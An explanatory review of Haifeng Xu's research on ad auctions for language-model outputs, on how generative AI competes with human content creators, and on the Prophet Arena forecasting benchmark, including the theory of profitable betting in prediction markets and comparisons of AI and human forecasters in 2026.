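Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads*, extended the idea to images. Each advertiser supplies a caption and bids for an image that matches it. The system uses the bids to guide the generation of several candidates, then picks the one with the highest total value. Truthful bidding is approximately the best strategy, and comes closer to being the best as the number of candidates grows. One of the two payment rules also gives advertisers little reason to misstate their captions, which partly addresses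 the token auction's lack of protection against misreported distributions. The method depends on an image-matching model that accurately estimates what advertisers want.

The original auction is based only on the advertisers' preferences, not the reader's. Most of the later designs add a value for user satisfaction or a penalty for straying from the model's normal answer. These additions may not be enough, because a platform could score well on satisfaction while misleading people. *LLMAdBench* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which users often failed to recognise ads in chatbot answers and sometimes preferred the answers with undisclosed ads.

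For now, some large platforms avoid the problem by keeping ads separate from the answer. ChatGPT Go and Google AI Overviews show a sponsored card below it, according to Liu, Zhang and colleagues.

### When AI competes with the people it learns from

Xu's AI2050 project is about people who make online content for a living. Schmidt Sciences says the project addresses the risks of uneven competition between humans and AI and distorted incentives for creators.

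*Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, including Xu, 2024), the first of two papers on the subject, generalised a model called the Tullock contest. In the textbook version, competitors exert effort to win part of a prize, and each one's share of the prize equals its share of the total effort. A competitor who can exert effort more easily gets more of the prize, but not necessarily all of it.

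Suppose a human and an AI compete for an audience worth 100, and effort costs the human four times as much. In equilibrium the human gets a share of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and keeps a profit of 4 after costs. That is a small profit, but the human has no reason to quit. This can change when a third competitor enters. If the AI's cost of effort is 1 and two humans have costs of 2 and 4, the human with the higher cost does best to drop out, while the other stays in. Competition with AI can therefore end some human creators' livelihoods even if it doesn't drive out all of them.

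Yao and colleagues concluded from theory and simulations that a stable balance between human and AI content is possible. Xu put the result more strongly in a 2025 interview, AI2050's *Community Perspective*, saying that in this model AI would supplement human creation but "will never override it". He called the finding very encouraging. He also said that the model's main simplifications are that all content loses popularity at the same speed and is equally hard to make.

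The second paper, *How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (Esmaeili, Bhawalkar and colleagues, again with Xu, 2024), drops the first of these simplifications by distinguishing topics such as news, where content quickly loses its value, from topics such as history, where it lasts. In the paper's model, human creation on each lasting topic eventually stops, and the creator's best plan is to delay this and earn as much as possible before the AI catches up.

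An example with made-up numbers shows why durability matters. Suppose an article costs a writer 3 to produce and earns 10/(1 + S), where S is the stock of useful human articles that an AI can learn from. On a history topic, each article permanently adds 1 to the stock. The first three articles earn 10, 5 and 3.3, but a fourth would earn only 2.5, so the writer stops. On a news topic, suppose the stock loses half its value before each new article appears. S is then always below 1 when a new article appears, so every article earns more than 5 and the writer never stops.

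Esmaeili and colleagues also describe a possible rebound. If people stop writing, the AI has less new material, its answers get worse, and demand for human work recovers. This rebound is more plausible for news than for history, because old material about history is still useful.

Evidence from online forums fits the second paper better than the first. In *From Competition to Collaboration*, Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026) cite a 25% fall in posts on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, within months of ChatGPT's release. They also cite research showing that the remaining questions have become harder, which suggests that people use the forum for what AI cannot answer. Many programming answers stay useful for years, so the second model would predict a decline. But forum contributors are volunteers, unlike creators who weigh earnings against costs. Some of the fall also comes from people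 asking a chatbot instead, and neither that nor the drop in answers shows that writers quit because AI outcompeted them.

### The risks Xu names, and who should pay

In the AI2050 interview, Xu warned that AI could drive more and more people out of content creation if platforms do not design their rewards well. People who know how to use AI would dominate, and eventually a few giant companies might create all the internet's content. AI developers would suffer too, because they need high-quality human work to train their models, and people with no incentive to create would stop supplying it. Xu was unsure whether creators would innovate more because AI can copy their existing work, or stop trying because the competition is too intense.

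Xu mostly proposes paying creators for their data. He expects authentic, high-quality data to become more valuable, and pointed to Google's payments to Reddit and OpenAI's deals with news companies. Since individual creators have little bargaining power, he suggested that they band together, or work through brokers who negotiate with AI companies and share out the revenue. This resembles the data market he proposed in 2022 and has the same unsolved problem of how to price each contribution.

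Fono and colleagues argue that money could harm forums, where people answer questions for reputation and a sense of community. If a forum sold access to its volunteers, they might feel exploited and leave. Fono and colleagues instead propose a trade in which an AI company sends the forum questions its model cannot answer well, and the forum publishes the ones its members would find interesting. The company gets expert answers to learn from, and the forum gets traffic.

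They simulated this with Stack Exchange data and three open models, measuring a question's value to the company by the model's uncertainty about it and its value to the forum by page views. The two sides often wanted different questions. Although neither revealed its private information, the company still got 51–63% of the estimated value it could have had under full cooperation, and the forum got 58–70%. Page views are a crude measure of a community's health, and no real volunteers took part, so the simulation cannot show whether volunteers would tolerate the arrangement.

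## Testing whether AI can forecast events

Xu's most recent work tests how well language models predict real events. In August 2025 the SIGMA lab launched Prophet Arena, a public contest in which models forecast outcomes such as petrol prices, football results and film awards. An early press report, *Can AI Predict the Future?* (Harvey, 2025), called the results "humbling".

Xu told the University of Chicago that leading models train on all available data, so they gradually memorise the answers to any fixed test. A model might then do very well in a difficult exam and still reason badly outside it. He said forecasting avoids this problem because the answers don't exist yet, so models can't have memorised them.

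The events come from prediction markets, mainly the exchange Kalshi, where a contract pays $1 if something happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 11 cents therefore implies a chance of about 11%. Prophet Arena adds 20 events a day. One event can include many yes-or-no contracts, such as one for each team that could win the NBA championship. At set times before the result, a search agent built on GPT-4o gathers recent news, and every model receives the same news and market prices. Each model gives a probability for every contract and a short explanation. Prophet Arena scores the forecasts once the result is known.

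*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), which Xu supervised jointly with Jibang Wu, evaluated 23 models on 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025. The events included 72,136 contracts. Sport made up 76% of the events and politics 7%, though the team found similar patterns after reweighting the categories.

### Brier scores and calibration

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. It separates careful forecasters from reckless ones, which counting correct predictions doesn't do. If something has a 60% chance of happening, a person who says 60% and a person who says 100% both expect it to happen, and both are right 60% of the time, but the first would score 0.24 on average and the second 0.40. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

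The university's article on the project describes a successful forecast by OpenAI's o3-mini. The model gave Toronto Football Club a 30% chance of winning a match, while the market price implied 11%. Toronto won, so the model's squared error was (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49 and the market's was (1 − 0.11)² = 0.79. A bet at the market price paid about nine times the stake. If Toronto had lost, the model's error would have been 0.09 and the market's 0.01.

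One win like this is almost no evidence of general skill. Even if 11% was correct, Toronto would win one such match in nine, and a contest with this many models and contracts will produce many successful long shots that someone can pick out afterwards. A proper test would need many matches where the model's forecast is 30% and the market's is 11%. The model would have the better Brier score if the underdogs won more than 20.5% of them, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

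Calibration is a separate measure of whether a forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 30% happen about 30% of the time. Yang and colleagues sorted each model's forecasts into bands, measured the gap in each band between the average forecast and the actual frequency, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more forecasts. Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If half of all contracts pay out, someone who always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which contracts are more likely to pay out.

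### The 2025 results

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Money back per $1 staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.94 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.90 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | $0.88 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.81 |

The paper highlights these five models. GPT-5's lead over the market on the Brier score is smaller than the margin of error, which is about 0.006 for each. All five were better calibrated than the market, though Gemini only slightly.

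The returns come from betting a dollar on every contract, on whichever side looks better value given the model's forecast. Every model lost money. Yang and colleagues nevertheless call the returns "promising" and write that the leading proprietary models consistently beat the market on this measure, which is wrong for Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The market baseline is also an odd comparison, because a forecaster who agrees with every price has no reason to prefer either side. The paper's rule is to buy Yes when the sides are tied, so the baseline's 90 cents is apparently the return from betting Yes on every contract.

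Models did best long before the result was known, when several had lower Brier scores than the market. Traders reacted faster to late news and were ahead in the final hours. Yang and colleagues excluded forecasts from the last three hours because those forecasts depend more on access to breaking news than on reasoning. In live sport, for example, traders can bet while watching the match. The exclusion is reasonable, but it makes the models look better compared with the market because it removes the period when the market is strongest.

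The team tested recall by asking models about 100 events from before their training cutoffs. GPT-5 was right about every economic and political event it reported remembering. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash reported recognising events in every category, but almost all of their answers on weather and politics were false. In a milder error, Gemini gave the right number-one song for July 2023 but matched it to a chart from two days after the date in the question. Nobody has yet measured how much faulty recall harms forecasts.

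Models also misread sources. News improved the average forecast but made some forecasts worse. Another language model scored the written explanations out of 5. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both got 3.66 for extracting evidence, but GPT-5 got 4.14 for combining it and Gemini got 3.19. Human raters checked 170 forecasts, and their scores differed from the AI rater's by less than half a point on average, so the gap in combining evidence is probably real, but some smaller differences may not be.

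Xu told the university that more advanced models tend to be slower to change their forecasts in response to news, while weaker ones change theirs very quickly. But when market prices approached certainty, the forecasts of Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of the five models, followed them least, while those of GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the price.

### Foresight or copying

The models saw market prices before forecasting, so matching the market is weak evidence that they can predict anything independently. A program that just repeated the price would have had a better Brier score than four of the five models in the table, although Boris Power, who leads applied research at OpenAI, has praised Prophet Arena as uniquely hard to cheat.

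Yang and colleagues reran the forecasts for 100 events with the news, the market prices or both removed. Models did best with both and worst with neither. With prices alone, they did only slightly worse on average than with both, though the quality of their forecasts varied more. Prices were therefore enough for most of the accuracy, which suggests that the models added little of their own. It doesn't prove that they were copying, since a good independent forecaster would often agree with the market.

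Calibration is somewhat better evidence that the models added something to the market prices. A program that copied prices would have the market's calibration error of 0.069, while three of the five models had errors of about 0.04. This improvement may not require foresight about particular events, though. If traders tend to overpay for long shots, a rule that slightly lowered the probability of every long shot would also improve calibration.

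A separate limitation is that all the models relied on a single search tool. This made the comparison of their reasoning fairer, but any story the tool missed was missed by every model, and a model that was good at research got no credit for it. *ForecastGym* (2026), a newer test of forecasting agents, cites a "time-gated search benchmark" that Prophet Arena has since added. The name suggests that models do their own searching, limited to what was available at the time.

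### Why accurate forecasters can lose money

GPT-5 roughly matched the market's accuracy but still lost 6 cents on the dollar. In July 2026, Xu and four co-authors published a theory of how accuracy and profit can diverge, *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan et al., 2026). Co-author Nicole Kagan works for Kalshi's research arm.

Earlier theory assumed an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and raises its price as people buy. Suppose the program starts at 11 cents for a Toronto contract and adds half a cent for each one it sells. A forecaster who gives Toronto a 30% chance buys until the price reaches 30 cents, which takes 38 contracts at an average of 20.5 cents. If Toronto wins, the forecaster makes 38 × (1 − 0.205) = $30.21. If Toronto loses, the forecaster loses 38 × 0.205 = $7.79. Both amounts are 100 times the difference between the forecaster's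 squared error and the market's. In this kind of market, a forecaster therefore makes money on average exactly when the forecast is more accurate than the price.

Kalshi and Polymarket, the largest prediction markets, use order books instead. Traders post offers, and buyers take what is available. If 38 contracts are on sale at 11 cents, the same purchase gains $33.82 or loses $4.18, which is $3.61 better either way. The bet now breaks even if the true chance is 11%, rather than 20.5%. If the true chance were 15%, the forecaster would be less accurate than the market but would still profit on average, because they correctly judged that the price was too low.

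Accurate forecasters can lose because an order book leaves them to decide what to buy and how much. The paper gives this example:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| Market price | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| True chance | 5% | 10% | 85% |

The forecast is very inaccurate, but it is closer to the truth than the market price. The two differ most on A, yet a forecaster who bets only on A loses 5 cents per contract on average. Betting against B is better. The Kelly criterion, a standard formula for sizing bets, can also fail because it assumes the forecast is correct. In another of the paper's examples, it loses 28% of the stake on average, even though the forecast is again more accurate than the market.

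Gu and colleagues' solution is what they call proper betting. Under the Brier score, the forecaster buys 2(p − q) contracts on each outcome, where p is the forecast and q is the price, and bets against the outcome if the number is negative. In the example above, this makes an average of 72 cents, thanks to the bet against B. They proved that

expected profit = accuracy gain + disagreement − price impact.

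The accuracy gain is how much better the forecast's expected score is than the price's. Disagreement is the sum of (p − q)² over the outcomes. Price impact is the extra cost when buying pushes the price up. With an automated market maker, disagreement and price impact cancel, leaving only the accuracy gain. On an order book, a forecaster who is more accurate than the price makes money on average as long as the price impact is no greater than the disagreement. For Toronto, that means paying an average of at most 20.5 cents per contract.

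They also proved that this is essentially the only strategy with such a guarantee. With any substantially different strategy, a forecaster can be more accurate than the market and still lose money on average. This is fairly obvious for a yes-or-no question, where the forecaster only has to pick the right side, but much less obvious with three or more outcomes. The guarantee doesn't cover the size of the profit, and a forecaster who beat the market last year may not do so next year.

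Under the theory, a bettor should also stake more when the disagreement is larger. But Prophet Arena staked a dollar on every contract, which may be part of the reason GPT-5 lost money.

### Trying the strategy

Gu and colleagues tested proper betting on 94,453 past forecasts by 18 models. The table breaks down the simulated returns of five of the stronger performers, as percentages of the money staked. The two GPT-5.5 entries used different prompts.

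| Model | From accuracy | From disagreement | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (C) | −15.6 | +22.9 | +7.3 |

Both versions of GPT-5.5 were less accurate than the market but still made money in the simulation, though version C's profit could be luck. They seem to have been right often enough about whether prices were too high or too low, but to have made their forecasts too far above or below those prices.

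Most of the 18 models lost money. For the top three models, proper betting beat simpler rules of thumb by 16 to 48 percentage points. Its advantage for GPT-5.5 was mostly within the margin of error, and the full Kelly strategy was too erratic for a useful comparison. The simulation assumed that bets never moved the price, so real returns would be lower.

Proper betting also has a different version for each scoring rule. In tests with artificial forecasters, the best version depended on whether the forecaster beat the market, which forecasters don't know in advance. The Brier version earned the most when the forecaster beat the market, and a logarithmic version lost the least when the forecaster did not.

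The team also gave a Gemini 3 agent $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. It finished with $360.67 after paying $26.31 in fees, a return of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%. The agent used a variant of the strategy that adjusts its holdings as prices move, whereas the simulations held every bet until the result. Gu and colleagues say they only wanted to see whether the strategy would work despite real fees and limited liquidity. It did at this scale, but a $200 account hardly moves prices, so the pilot is little evidence of how the strategy would perform with larger sums.

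### AI against skilled humans in 2026

The Prophet Arena scores from 2025 are now out of date. Lightning Rod reports in *how we built the number 1 ai forecaster* that its Foresight V3 reached first place on the leaderboard, ahead of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. This is the company's own account, and newer models have since replaced those rivals. In more recent data from Gu and colleagues, the top three models beat the market's Brier score by 0.003 to 0.008, a small but statistically significant lead.

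The forecasting platform Metaculus compares bots with ten professional forecasters and hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question on the platform's scoring system. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

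Metaculus's results also suggest that Prophet Arena's fixed setup understates what AI can do. Metaculus runs its own simple bots, which get a news summary and a standard prompt, much like the models in Prophet Arena. At least one of these bots had reached the top ten in every earlier tournament, but none did in spring 2026. The winner that season used several search and news services and combined multiple runs.

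ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. By July 2026 several systems were statistically tied with them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, a first for AI. But the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, so it has to adjust statistically for the AI systems and humans answering different questions, and this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

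Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the leading systems may just be aggregating market prices. It also argues that many of the "market" questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are really database lookups. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but Prophet Arena raises the same concern about copying. Metaculus hides its professional forecasts, which only partly addresses the concern because bots can still look up prices elsewhere.

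Some sceptics have changed their minds, including de Neufville (2026). A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. By August 2026, when AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition open to humans, he thought the models were close to doing so. He also works with an AI forecasting company.

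Xu's "single greatest vision" for Prophet Arena is to "democratize forecasting". He argues that everyone needs to make predictions but most people find it difficult, and that models could help them plan by combining many opinions and explaining their reasoning. The site shows the models' sources and reasoning, and lets users adjust forecasts for their own risk tolerance. Cost is a good argument for the idea, since a team of superforecasters charges thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

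People making plans often need to know what will happen if they do something, but the evidence on such conditional questions is much weaker. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones, and that experts still rate the systems below top superforecasters. Even an accurate answer can mislead. A forecast might correctly say that the economy will be worse if the opposition wins an election, but only because a bad economy makes an opposition win more likely.
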